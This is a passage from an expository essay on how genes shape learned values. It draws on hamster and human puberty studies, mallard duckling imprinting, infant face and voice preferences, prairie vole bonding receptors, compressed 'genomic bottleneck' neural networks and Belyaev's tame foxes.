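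Two males with the same testosterone, and so the same reward from the scent, would presumably come to value it about equally, so the answer to the same-reward comparison is probably "no" for this value. Of the cases so far, this one fits the compact-reward proposal best, provided that the timetable for releasing hormones counts as part of what the genome specifies. The answer is different for males that miss puberty. Giving them adult levels of testosterone does not give them adult behaviour, and a reward function that depends only on the current level of the hormone can't explain why.

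### What human studies can separate

People are harder to study because their hormones rise as they get older. Bjork, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Adolescents, Adults and Rewards*, scanned the brains of 24 people aged 12 to 17 and 24 people aged 22 to 42 while they played for money. A difference between such groups might come from hormones, from age, or from a few dollars meaning more to a 13-year-old.

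Brain-scanning studies have produced conflicting results. Bell describes some in which adolescents' reward regions were less active than adults' before an expected reward, and many in which those regions responded more strongly to rewards. Researchers still dispute whether adolescents enjoy things less than adults and so seek more excitement, or enjoy them more.

Following the same people over time lets researchers compare each person's change in hormones with the change in their own brain. Barbara Braams and her colleagues did this in a study published in 2015. They scanned 299 people aged 8 to 27, and 254 people two years later. The nucleus accumbens's response to winning money was greatest in adolescence, and changes in the response were related to changes in testosterone.

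*A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum* reports nearly the opposite. Among 464 people aged 7 to 19, many of them from poor families, the response in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, fell from early to middle adolescence and then rose again. It did not vary with stage of puberty. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of participants, which may explain some of the conflict. For now, neither an adolescent peak in the response to rewards nor a link with puberty is well established. Sex might become rewarding at puberty without any change in how the brain responds to winning money.

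Bell also cites research on adolescents of the same age, so age can't explain the differences between them. Boys with more testosterone had more white matter, the tissue that connects distant parts of the brain. The relationship was stronger in boys with a short version of the gene for the testosterone receptor. This gene may therefore change how testosterone affects the brain, but we can't infer what a boy values from the volume of his white matter.

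Medical conditions could separate the effects of hormones from those of age more cleanly. Some people are born with too little GnRH and don't go through puberty until doctors treat them, sometimes in adulthood. If men who started treatment at 25 had different values from men who started at 14, the timing of the hormones might be responsible. In 2020 Talia Shirazi and her colleagues combined studies of men with and without this condition and found that later exposure to sex hormones was associated with slightly poorer spatial skills. This would fit a window that closes gradually, as in the hamsters, but spatial skill isn't a value. A man who starts puberty at 25 has spent his teens looking like a child, so any difference in his values could also come from how other people treated him.

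Doctors can also halt unusually early puberty with drugs that stop the pituitary's signals. Comparing treated children with others their age would be informative, but the available studies are mostly small and focus on intelligence and emotional problems rather than what the children find rewarding.

*Effects of suppressing gonadal hormones on response to novel objects* describes a more direct test in rats. Starting at 28 days of age, researchers gave young rats a drug that blocks GnRH, then offered them a choice of new and familiar objects at 40 days. The treated males showed less preference for new objects than untreated males did. The drug made no significant difference to females, which were already less drawn to novelty. In males, adolescent hormones seem to increase the appetite for new things. One could describe this as a larger reward for novelty or as a change in a learning parameter,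 the tendency to explore.

### When puberty starts

Genes influence when puberty begins as well as what happens during it. Twin studies suggest that between about half and four-fifths of the variation in its timing within a population is associated with genetic differences, a share called heritability. In 2024 Katherine Kentistou and her colleagues reported 1,080 genetic signals associated with age at first menstruation, based on the genomes of about 800,000 women. Together these signals accounted for about 11% of the variation in that age, so researchers have yet to trace most of the genetic influence.

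Starting puberty earlier could change a person's values even if puberty made the same things rewarding at any age. A girl who develops at 10 looks older than her classmates, and older teenagers may start to include her. She then gets praise, attention and embarrassment several years before a late developer does, and from different people. Her genes have influenced what she learns by changing her body, without any special circuit in her brain.

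This makes the effects of early puberty hard to interpret. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that their hamster findings may be relevant to why children who mature early are at greater risk of aggressive behaviour, since testosterone increased attacks only in immature males. But older friends could also encourage a child to fight. Each hamster met a single opponent for ten minutes, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk comes from friends.

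Puberty may also change how readily someone learns. *The Teenage Brain*, a review of the hamster research, describes a growing ability to adjust behaviour after social experience. It attributes social maturation in males to both the organizational and the activational effects of hormones from the testes. In the mice that learned to prefer bedding they had shared with cage mates, this learning was also strongest around sexual maturity, though that alone doesn't show that sex hormones caused it.

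Suppose that the company of older friends becomes rewarding at puberty, with r = 1, and that the learning rate for social rewards falls from 0.2 at age 11 to 0.05 at age 14 (these numbers are invented). A girl who reaches puberty at 11 and then spends five evenings with such friends learns to value their company at 0.67. Her cousin, who reaches puberty at 14, values it at only 0.23 after five equally enjoyable evenings. As with the stew, more evenings would close the gap.

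Jacob Cannell has speculated that strong curiosity combined with late puberty could explain much of the variation in talent for abstract subjects. He offers no direct test, and the idea concerns ability more than values. But it treats the timing of puberty as something that can differ between people with the same rewards, as it does between the girl and her cousin. A defender of the compact-reward proposal can add that timing to the reward function, but this would not account for the falling learning rate or for which friends happen to be around at 11 or 14.

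## Ducklings and infants: behaviour that produces its own training experience

A girl who reaches puberty early may learn different things than her classmates do because people treat her differently once her body changes. Genes can also affect what an animal learns by making it behave in ways that it then learns from. A mallard duckling, for example, calls while still inside the egg and learns from its own calls.

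### Ducklings that cannot hear themselves

A mallard hen has a call that makes her ducklings follow her out of the nest. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb hatched mallard and wood ducklings in incubators, where they could not hear any hen, and let them choose between recordings of a mallard hen and a wood duck hen. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) reports that the ducklings approached the call of their own species. Mallard ducklings are attracted to the call's speed, about four notes a second, and wood ducklings to notes that fall in pitch at around 1,200 hertz.

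This preference would have counted as innate in Lorenz's deprivation experiment, because the ducklings had never heard a hen. But mallard embryos start to call a few days before they hatch, so the ducklings had already heard themselves and their siblings in the neighbouring eggs.

Gottlieb opened some eggs just before the embryos would have started calling and coated the embryos' vocal organs with surgical glue to silence them. He also kept them away from other eggs. After hatching, these ducklings responded less selectively than usual to the mallard call. A recent review, *Developmental and dynamic systems*, reports that silencing the embryos eliminated their preference for the call, but in his own summary Gottlieb wrote only that they lacked their "usual highly selective response".

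Silenced embryos still developed the preference if they heard suitable recordings of duckling calls, so the operation itself did not prevent it. Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, found that the recordings had to include calls at four notes a second, along with the normal variations. A duckling's call does not sound much like a hen's, but both have this speed, so the embryo learns something from its own voice that also applies to its mother's.

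Hearing these calls also protects a duckling from becoming attached to the wrong species. Gottlieb showed in 1987 that silenced ducklings could learn to prefer a chicken's call to a wood duck's. He later found, to his surprise, that silenced ducklings that had heard enough of a chicken's call preferred it even to a mallard's, unless they had also heard the calls of ducklings.

Canalization is the tendency of development to stay on its normal course despite disturbances. Conrad Waddington, who made the idea famous, pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley shaped by genes. Gottlieb argues that an animal's normal experience can shape the valley too, and his ducklings are a good example. A mallard embryo calls at about the right speed because of the body and brain its genes helped to build, so the ducklings don't show that genes matter less than Waddington thought. Outside a laboratory,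 the embryo also nearly always has siblings within earshot, and evolution can build on such a dependable experience almost as it builds on a gene.

Other birds may not need to hear themselves in the same way. When researchers transplanted brain tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, the chicks that hatched preferred the call of a quail hen. Changes in the chicks' own voices could not explain this preference, so the transplanted tissue must have affected it in some other way.

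Claims that a duckling's preference is innate also need caution. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021) found that day-old mallards imprinted more readily on sounds made from mallard calls than on white noise, which they interpret as a strong innate preference. But ordinary day-old ducklings have already heard their own calls for days, starting in the egg, so the preference could develop in ducklings that have never heard a hen and still depend on what they heard before hatching.

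### Following and company

Ducklings also have to learn what their mother looks like, and their own behaviour again provides some of the experience they learn from. Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985), in *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, let 24-hour-old mallards follow a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. One and two days later, the ducklings chose between this hen and a stuffed redhead, another species of duck. They preferred the mallard only if they had also spent time with other ducklings.

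Lickliter and Gottlieb (1988), in *Social specificity*, report that the duckling's companions had to be mallards too. Dyer, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1989), in *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*, add that the duckling must actively follow the hen. An inborn tendency to follow a large moving object and huddle with siblings therefore helps determine which adult the duckling later prefers.

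Two mallard embryos could have identical reward functions, but one could have a mutation that keeps it silent until it hatches. If both grow up in isolation and hear a chicken's call for long enough, only the silent one may come to prefer that call. Their values would then differ because of a genetic difference in the vocal organ, not in the reward function. A defender of the compact-reward proposal could give both ducklings a rule such as "enjoy calls at the speed you heard in the egg", but this rule would not explain why they had heard different things.

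### Practice in the dark

Gottlieb (2007), in *Probabilistic epigenesis*, generalises from such cases, arguing that parts of the nervous system start working before they are mature and that this early activity helps them mature. The activity need not involve behaviour or the outside world.

A mouse's eyes stay closed for about two weeks after birth, but waves of activity already sweep across its retinas. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues in Michael Crair's laboratory at Yale found that, for a few days before the eyes open, these waves tend to move in one direction, much as a scene flows past an animal running forward. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, neurons in the superior colliculus later responded abnormally to movement. The waves give the mouse's brain something like practice at processing the motion it will see once its eyes open.

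Young songbirds produce their own training experience more visibly, by practising their song. *Vocal learning in animals and humans* reports that young male zebra finches housed with their parents learn precise copies of their father's song, often with its elements in the same order. Doupe and Kuhl compared birdsong with human speech and concluded that both birds and babies depend strongly on hearing themselves practise as well as on hearing adults. Birds surgically deafened after they have memorised a song but before they have practised never learn to sing it properly.

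Babies' practice also changes how other people behave. Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, asked some mothers to respond as soon as their eight-month-olds made a sound, for instance by smiling and touching them. Other mothers gave similar responses that were not timed to their baby's sounds. Only the babies whose mothers responded promptly began to babble in a more advanced way. The mother's attention could be a reward, but the baby has to babble before she can respond.

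The retinal waves affect what a mouse can perceive and babbling affects what a baby can say, but neither is yet an example of self-produced experience shaping a value. Researchers would have to show that the experience changes what the learner seeks out or cares about, as it does in the ducklings.

### Why newborns look at faces

In 1991 Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues reported that babies in roughly their first hour of life turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with its features scrambled. Johnson and Morton explained this with two systems, modelled on those of the chick. A crude inborn system points the baby towards faces, and a second system, in the cortex, learns from what she sees.

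The first system may lie below the cortex, in a route through the superior colliculus to the amygdala. In 1998 Francesca Simion and colleagues tested newborns with one eye covered and found that they preferred face-like patterns on the outer side of their view, which sends the most information along this route. But Simion's group also found that newborns like patterns with more detail in the top half, even when the patterns don't look like faces. The inborn bias may therefore be a general one that happens to favour faces.

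Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, compare three explanations of how parts of the cortex come to specialise in faces:

1. The visual cortex starts out organised by simple features such as curved edges and position in the field of view. Because babies often see faces close up and straight ahead, the same patch of cortex keeps responding to them and eventually specialises.
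2. An inborn template below the cortex directs babies' attention to faces, or sends signals to the future face areas.
3. Babies look at faces because they enjoy it when people respond to them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in social attention and reward, then guides the development of the face areas.

The first explanation relies only on well-understood processes, but it doesn't explain why a newborn wants to look at faces. The researchers knew of no direct evidence for the second from primate brains. Scans of infant macaques had shown no special response to faces in the amygdala, although a negative result from an infant scan is weak evidence. The third would fit the compact-reward proposal best, because a simple reward for social contact would lead babies to train themselves on faces. But it probably can't explain the first hour of life, when babies have had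 hardly any social contact. Powell and colleagues allow that all three mechanisms may contribute.

Experiments on monkeys show that much of this depends on experience. In one, three infant macaques never saw a face because the people who fed and played with them wore welder's masks. By 200 days old, macaques normally have areas of cortex that respond selectively to faces, but these monkeys had none even at 400 days. They looked at hands about as much as other macaques look at faces. Their brains also responded more to hands than usual, but the responses to hands did not simply take over the places where face areas normally develop.

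Yoichi Sugita reported a different result in 2008. His macaques also grew up without seeing faces, for between six months and two years, but they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. So it isn't clear whether monkeys need to see faces to be interested in them. After a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, Sugita's monkeys became good at telling apart the kind they had seen and poor at telling apart the other kind.

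### From faces to hands

What babies see changes greatly in their first two years, partly because of what they do. In 2016, Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith published recordings from small cameras worn on the heads of 34 babies aged 1 to 24 months. Faces were common in the youngest babies' recordings, but with age they became rarer and hands became more common. These were usually other people's hands, touching or holding something.

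A one-month-old sees whoever leans over the cradle, while an older baby can sit up, reach for a toy and watch what somebody else does with it. How a baby moves also affects what it sees. Researchers who fitted 13-month-olds with eye-trackers found that those crawling mostly saw the floor, while those walking could see the room and the people in it.

A baby who already knows a lot about faces when hands start to fill her view could be well placed to learn where people are looking. The computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that Marblestone cites learned this from videos, using faces and the moments when a hand touched an object. It relied on an inborn cue to find the hands. Without such a cue, the learning methods that the researchers tried did not pick out hands from the same videos, because hands are small and change shape constantly.

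This model shows what could work, but nobody has shown that babies do it this way. It also covers only perception. Knowing where her father is looking may help a girl learn which things matter to him, but she still has to care what he thinks of them.

### From looking to liking

Good evidence shows that some preferences follow exposure, and the best of it concerns sounds. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let newborns control a tape recorder by changing the rhythm of their sucking, and the babies tended to suck in the rhythm that played their own mother's voice. In 1986 DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked women to read a particular story aloud every day for about the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns sucked to hear that story rather than a new one, even when another woman read it. Because the researchers arranged what the babies heard, exposure must have caused the preference.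 The babies also worked to hear the story, so it had become rewarding to them.

Languages give similar results. In 2010 Krista Byers-Heinlein and colleagues found that newborns whose mothers spoke only English preferred English to Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, while newborns whose mothers spoke both were about equally interested in each. Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 2007 that, at ten months, American babies preferred to take a toy from someone who had spoken English, and French babies from someone who had spoken French.

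From the first day, exposure affects which faces babies prefer. Newborns soon look longer at their mother than at a stranger, but F. Z. Sai found in 2005 that they did so only if they had heard her speak since birth. Her voice, which they know from the womb, seems to help them learn to prefer her face. In 2002 Paul Quinn and colleagues found that three- and four-month-olds generally looked longer at women's faces than at men's. The few babies whose fathers had mainly looked after them looked longer at men's faces, although with so few families, other differences between them could explain this.

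Looking is a weaker measure of preference than sucking to hear a story or reaching for a toy, because babies also stare at things that puzzle them. Losing a skill is also different from coming to dislike something. Dupoux and colleagues cite a study in which babies could tell monkey faces apart at six months but not at nine, which doesn't show that they had come to care less about monkeys.

It is also unclear whether these early preferences last. One study found that Korean adults who had been adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine recognised white faces better than Asian ones. Recognition can evidently adapt to new surroundings well after infancy, and perhaps preference can too. The larger claim that people care about other people because they looked at faces as newborns is conjecture, and evidence from blind children makes it doubtful. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg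 followed a small group of babies blind from birth and found that they became attached to their parents through voice and touch.

Even a small inborn bias can have a lasting effect if it influences what a baby experiences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baby's interests are like tokens in a bag. She starts with three tokens for faces and one for toys. Each time she looks around, she draws a token at random, looks at that kind of thing, enjoys it and puts the token back with another of the same kind. The chance that she looks at a face is

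P(face) = F / (F + T)

where F and T are the numbers of face and toy tokens. At first this is 0.75. On average it stays at 0.75 however many times she looks, because her own choices keep renewing the original bias. If her parents instead showed her 50 faces and 50 toys and added a token for each, she would have 53 face tokens out of 104, and her bias would shrink to 0.51.

Unlike the gap between fast and slow learners in the stew example, this bias doesn't fade with more experience, because the baby chooses the experience. Faces and toys are equally enjoyable each time, so the bias doesn't come from a difference in reward. In the model, about one in eight babies who start with this bias end up looking at toys more often than faces by chance, because of the tokens they drew early on.

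### An inherited curriculum

Dupoux and colleagues argue that animals inherit a starting point for learning and an internal curriculum, a developmental programme that gradually makes perception, action and learning more complex. Newborn babies see only blurry shapes and can't control each muscle separately, so they start with a simpler learning problem. They also select what they learn from by looking longest at moderately complex sequences, which they can follow and still learn from.

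In the design that Dupoux and colleagues propose for artificial learners, System A learns by observing and System B learns by acting. A third part, System M, decides what the other two should attend to, when they should learn and what internal rewards they should receive. It stays fixed throughout the learner's life, while A and B change:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

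Here φ plays the role of the genes, Init builds the newborn learner from them, and Env is the environment in which it acts. The mallard embryo fits this scheme well, because its calls are actions and what it hears as a result trains its perception. System M controls more than reward, so changing φ could alter what the learner comes to want without changing any reward.

The proposal is only a blueprint, but other researchers have tested whether artificial learners benefit from getting experience in the order a baby does. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces. Those that saw blurred pictures before sharp ones coped better with different levels of blur than those that saw only sharp pictures. In 2025 Zejin Lu and colleagues also imitated how people's sensitivity to contrast and colour develops, and their networks came to rely more on shape and less on texture,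 as people do.

In 2023, Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained models on videos from babies' head cameras. The models learned best when they started with videos from the youngest babies, apparently because those scenes are simpler and change more slowly. But when Steven Feng and colleagues trained language models on conversations with children in 2024, putting the conversations in order of the child's age made little difference.

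All of these experiments measured how well the learners recognised things or handled language. To test whether a curriculum can shape values, researchers would need to give learners the same reward function and the same experiences in different orders, then see whether they came to seek different things. Finding a good curriculum by imitating evolution would be harder still. Dupoux and colleagues point out that each simulated lifetime would provide only one data point about φ, so the search would need millions of lifetimes.

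## Voles and compressed networks: innate behaviour through wiring

A curriculum affects what a learner experiences and in what order. Genes also affect the circuits it starts with, and voles show how much a small difference in those circuits can matter. After living and mating with a female, a male prairie vole usually prefers her company to other females'. Biologists call this attachment a pair bond. Male meadow voles, a closely related species, usually don't form one. Fewer than 5% of mammal species live in pairs as prairie voles do.

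### A receptor in a new place

Both species use the hormones vasopressin and oxytocin as signals in the brain, but only cells with the right receptors respond to them. Prairie voles have many more vasopressin 1a receptors in the ventral pallidum, an area on the brain's dopamine reward pathway. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors in reward-related circuits than promiscuous montane voles do, while montane voles have more in areas that control sexual behaviour.

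The gene for the vasopressin receptor is more than 99% identical across these species, but prairie voles have a stretch of repetitive DNA beside it that meadow voles lack. Neighbouring DNA helps determine which cells make the receptor. Mice that carry the prairie vole's gene and its neighbouring DNA develop a pattern of receptors similar to the prairie vole's.

*Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (Lim, Wang and colleagues, 2004) tested whether moving the receptor could make meadow voles bond. The researchers used a virus to carry the prairie vole's gene for the receptor into the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles. Each male later lived with a sexually receptive female for 24 hours. The researchers then tethered her in one chamber and an unfamiliar female in another, let the male move freely between them for three hours, and timed how long he huddled with each.

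In 11 males the gene reached the ventral pallidum and raised the number of receptors there to about three times the usual level, close to that of a prairie vole. Another 11 males received an unrelated gene as a control. In nine more the injection missed the ventral pallidum, and these males served as a second control group.

All 11 males with the extra receptors huddled longer with their partner than with the stranger. Only 12 of the 20 control males did, about what chance would produce. If the treated males had chosen at random, all 11 would have preferred their partner in about one in 2,000 experiments. Five of the nine misplaced injections contained the receptor gene, so where the gene is injected seems to matter, though five animals are too few to be sure.

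The treated males resembled prairie voles only in part. They approached pups sooner than control males, but did not retrieve them faster or spend more time in contact with them. Because the males were already adults when treated, most of the circuitry for a pair bond must already exist in meadow voles. The two species may therefore differ less in which neurons connect than in which ones respond to vasopressin. That is still a difference in wiring in the broad sense, because the circuit works differently before the male has met a mate.

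One gene is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the species. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* found that most of the genes it examined differed in activity between prairie and meadow voles that had never mated. The receptor also explains little about why some prairie voles bond more readily than others. Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, found that these differences were not heritable in their colony and were only weakly associated with receptor density.

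### Bonding without oxytocin receptors

Earlier drug experiments had suggested that prairie voles also need oxytocin to bond. Voles given oxytocin bonded without mating, and drugs that blocked its receptor prevented bonding. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) by editing the receptor's gene. They bred three lines of prairie voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that none had working oxytocin receptors. After a week with a normal partner, males and females from all three lines still preferred that partner to a stranger. The work involved three laboratories and two designs of test chamber, so a quirk of one set-up is unlikely to explain the result.

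The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected other receptors too. A vole born without oxytocin receptors may also compensate as it develops, and oxytocin can act through the vasopressin receptor. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler compensation.

A week together may also be long enough to hide a difference. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) gave the animals less time. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. Females without it formed the preference after a full day, and males after a week. A reviewer of the paper noted that voles without the receptor might form the preference more slowly or be less sensitive to whatever leads to it.

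If they simply learn more slowly, they resemble the child who takes more Sundays to expect a good stew. But after bonding they still differed from normal voles in one way, as they were friendlier to strangers of the opposite sex when their partner was absent. Preferring a partner and rejecting other potential mates therefore seem to be partly separate.

Oxytocin receptors also affect friendships between prairie voles of the same sex. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and their colleagues found that voles without the receptor took longer to make friends. The Transmitter's *oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships* adds that the friendships were less stable. According to Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship*, these voles worked no harder at a lever to reach a friend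 than to reach a stranger. Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry* quotes Beery, who thinks oxytocin has less to do with how social voles are than with "who they are social with".

### More reward, or reward for one individual

Lim and colleagues favour the view that the vasopressin receptor attaches reward more firmly to one particular female, rather than making a female's company more rewarding. Mice without this receptor have trouble telling individuals apart, and rats with extra receptors remember other rats for longer. The researchers propose that the pleasure of sex and the smell of the partner activate the same part of the forebrain at the same time, and that the receptor there helps the male associate them.

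The learning rule for Garcia's rats, which has a separate rate κ for each pairing, can show how the explanations differ. In an example with invented numbers, a male vole mates five times with one female. He learns to like both her own smell and the cues that all females share. His attraction to her is the sum of the two, but only the shared cues attract him to a stranger.

| Male | Attraction to partner | Attraction to stranger |
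|---|---|---|
| Untreated: reward of 1, κ of 0.05 for each kind of cue | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Stronger association: κ for her own smell raised to 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| More reward: reward raised to 2, κ unchanged | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Extra reward would make both the partner and a stranger more attractive, while a stronger association with the partner's smell would make only the partner more attractive. Lim's treated males huddled more with their partners than control males did, but not significantly more with strangers. They had also mated about as often as the control males. This fits the stronger association better, although a male can't huddle with two females at once, so more time with his partner could hide a greater liking for strangers.

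*Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* reports that male prairie voles with extra vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum came to prefer a female after 17 hours together, even though she was not sexually receptive. The extra receptors may have made her company more rewarding, or they may have made a small reward enough to form a bond.

The receptor in the ventral pallidum could affect either reward or learning, because a circuit in the reward pathway can carry a reward signal and also help an animal learn what the reward came from. When Lim and colleagues blocked one type of dopamine receptor before the males lived with the females again, the treated males no longer preferred their partners. This result fits both explanations because, as with the hamsters, the drug could have reduced the pleasure or prevented the learning.

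A difference in wiring also doesn't show that reward is unchanged, because genes can change a reward function only by changing some circuit. To test whether the receptor makes female company more rewarding in general, researchers could compare how hard treated and untreated males work to reach a female they have never met. If it does, the treated males should work harder.

### A small network that builds a large one

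Researchers can build an ability into an artificial network and test it without any reward or further training. Zador contrasts current AI, which relies mainly on learning, with animals, which rely on innate structure. He calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. In 2024 he and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested whether a short set of instructions could produce a network that works straight away.

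An artificial neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights usually start at random, and training adjusts them. Shuvaev and colleagues instead used a second, much smaller network to generate the starting weights, as genes help to build a newborn's brain. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Give every neuron in the large network a label made of 0s and 1s. Each digit plays the role of a molecule that a real neuron might carry on its surface.
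2. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on a task.
3. Give the small network the labels of two neurons and train it to predict the weight of the connection between them.
4. Use the small network to generate all the weights of the large one, replacing the weights it has just learned.
5. Train the large network briefly from this new starting point, and repeat steps 3 to 5. For the image tasks the team did this 500 times.
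6. Test the large network with only the generated weights, before any further training.

If bᵢ and bⱼ are the labels of neurons i and j, the small network g produces each weight by

wᵢⱼ = g(bᵢ, bⱼ)

This saves space because g has far fewer weights than the network it generates. The aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀ + c × H

Here E₀ is the large network's error before training, H is the amount of information in the small network, and c sets the penalty on the small network's size. In practice the researchers chose a size for the small network and reduced the error as far as they could.

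Each cycle somewhat resembles a generation in which an individual learns and then passes on its genes. But what the large network learns goes directly into the next generation's "genes", as if a blacksmith's children inherited his muscles. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this method is biologically unrealistic, but they used it because it is much faster than random mutation and selection, and they think the overall effect is similar.

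### Performance before training

For handwritten digits, a small network with 1,973 adjustable numbers generated a large one with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The large network identified 94% of new digits correctly without further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
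| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the network did no better than guessing, so its ability depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their general size.

The method also worked for BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships. The generated network played nearly as well as a trained one from its first game, even with about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run forwards, a network generated with 4.9-fold compression performed nearly at its final level on the first attempt. The uncompressed network had only about 6,000 weights.

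On the photographs, the generated weights gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards. A network with weights generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started with random weights. But a network given only the first two layers of weights generated for the photographs learned to recognise house numbers faster than one given the same two layers copied directly from a trained network. Compression had apparently kept features that are useful in many pictures and discarded some that were specific to the original photographs.

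A human genome would need far more than 3,500-fold compression to specify a whole brain. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the neurons' labels lengthen slowly as the number of neurons grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 are enough for a human brain. The smallest possible generating network grows only in proportion to the length of these labels, although nobody has shown that such a small network could generate a useful brain.

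### Later work on the bottleneck

Real development also involves chance. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the method that generates a range for each weight instead of a single number. Zador's laboratory argues in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) that random wiring can be useful because it makes individuals differ. If wiring influences values, two animals with the same genes and reward function could have different values partly by chance.

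*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) compares Shuvaev's method with one from 2023 that uses explicit rules for how genes interact. The 2023 method builds the table of weights between n neurons by multiplying three smaller tables, of sizes n × g, g × g and g × n, where g is the number of genes. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, the smaller tables hold 40,400 numbers and produce a million weights, a compression of about 25-fold. The 2025 paper proposes starting with a plan for how types of cells connect within and between brain areas, and then letting learning refine the connections.

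*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (June 2026) applied the method to tasks that require memory, using networks whose activity depends on earlier input. One task was to judge whether a count was odd or even, and another was to decide whether something matched an example shown earlier. Networks with generated weights did as well as directly trained ones on both tasks, although their weights were far more compressible.

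### Inborn estimates and lasting values

The image results weaken Turner's point that genes can't predict where a concept will be, although recognising a horse doesn't mean caring about horses. If genes supply a ready-made horse detector, they can also supply a connection from it. This works only for things that ancestors met often enough for selection to favour a detector, which excludes a letter from the hospital, for example.

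The BeamRider network comes closer to having values. Before a new player has scored a point, it already estimates the future reward for each of its nine possible actions. Reward still had a part in producing these estimates, because the player inherits them from earlier generations, in which the large network learned from the game score.

Such an estimate may not last. If an animal starts life expecting a reward of 0.8 from a food that brings none, and its learning rate is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.26 after five meals and 0.09 after ten. To produce a lasting value, the starting weights have to affect what the animal later does or learns.

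In HalfCheetah, for example, networks that started with random weights often learned to tumble along or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started with generated weights learned only to run normally. The reward function was the same, but the starting weights influenced which rewarding solution the network settled on. This is a difference in habit and not clearly one in values, since both kinds of network were rewarded for moving forwards.

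A difference in values could persist if an animal's inborn estimate of a reward kept it from finding out that the estimate was wrong. Suppose two animals would both get a reward of 1 from a certain berry, but one is born expecting 0.5 and the other −0.5. If each eats only what it expects to enjoy, the first tries the berry and comes to like it more, while the second avoids it for life.

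## Tame foxes and human twins: inherited temperament and learning parameters

A young fox that fears people keeps away from them, so it never finds out whether it would enjoy their company, much as the animal born expecting a berry to taste bad never finds out how it tastes. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for how they reacted to people. The resulting foxes are tame, and the experimenters report that they also become fearful later than other foxes, which gives them longer to get used to people.

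Belyaev selected for temperament, an animal's characteristic way of reacting, such as timidly or boldly. Temperament is partly heritable in people too, and so are many of their values. It is less clear whether the genes involved act through reward or in some other way.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years of the experiment. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team scored the foxes for tameness at seven or eight months and bred only the tamest. In later years, these were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes, most of which lived in cages and had only brief contact with people.

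By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The team called these foxes the "domesticated elite". They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% of the population by 1999.

A fox pup's tameness appears to come from its genes, not from the mother who carried or raised it. Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues (2011), in *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox*, report that researchers found evidence for this by swapping pups between tame and ordinary mothers and by transplanting embryos. The institute also bred a second line of foxes for aggression towards people, and the behaviour of the two lines soon stopped overlapping.

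Trut estimates that genetic differences account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter. A standard formula then gives a rough idea of how fast selection should work:

change per generation = heritability × S

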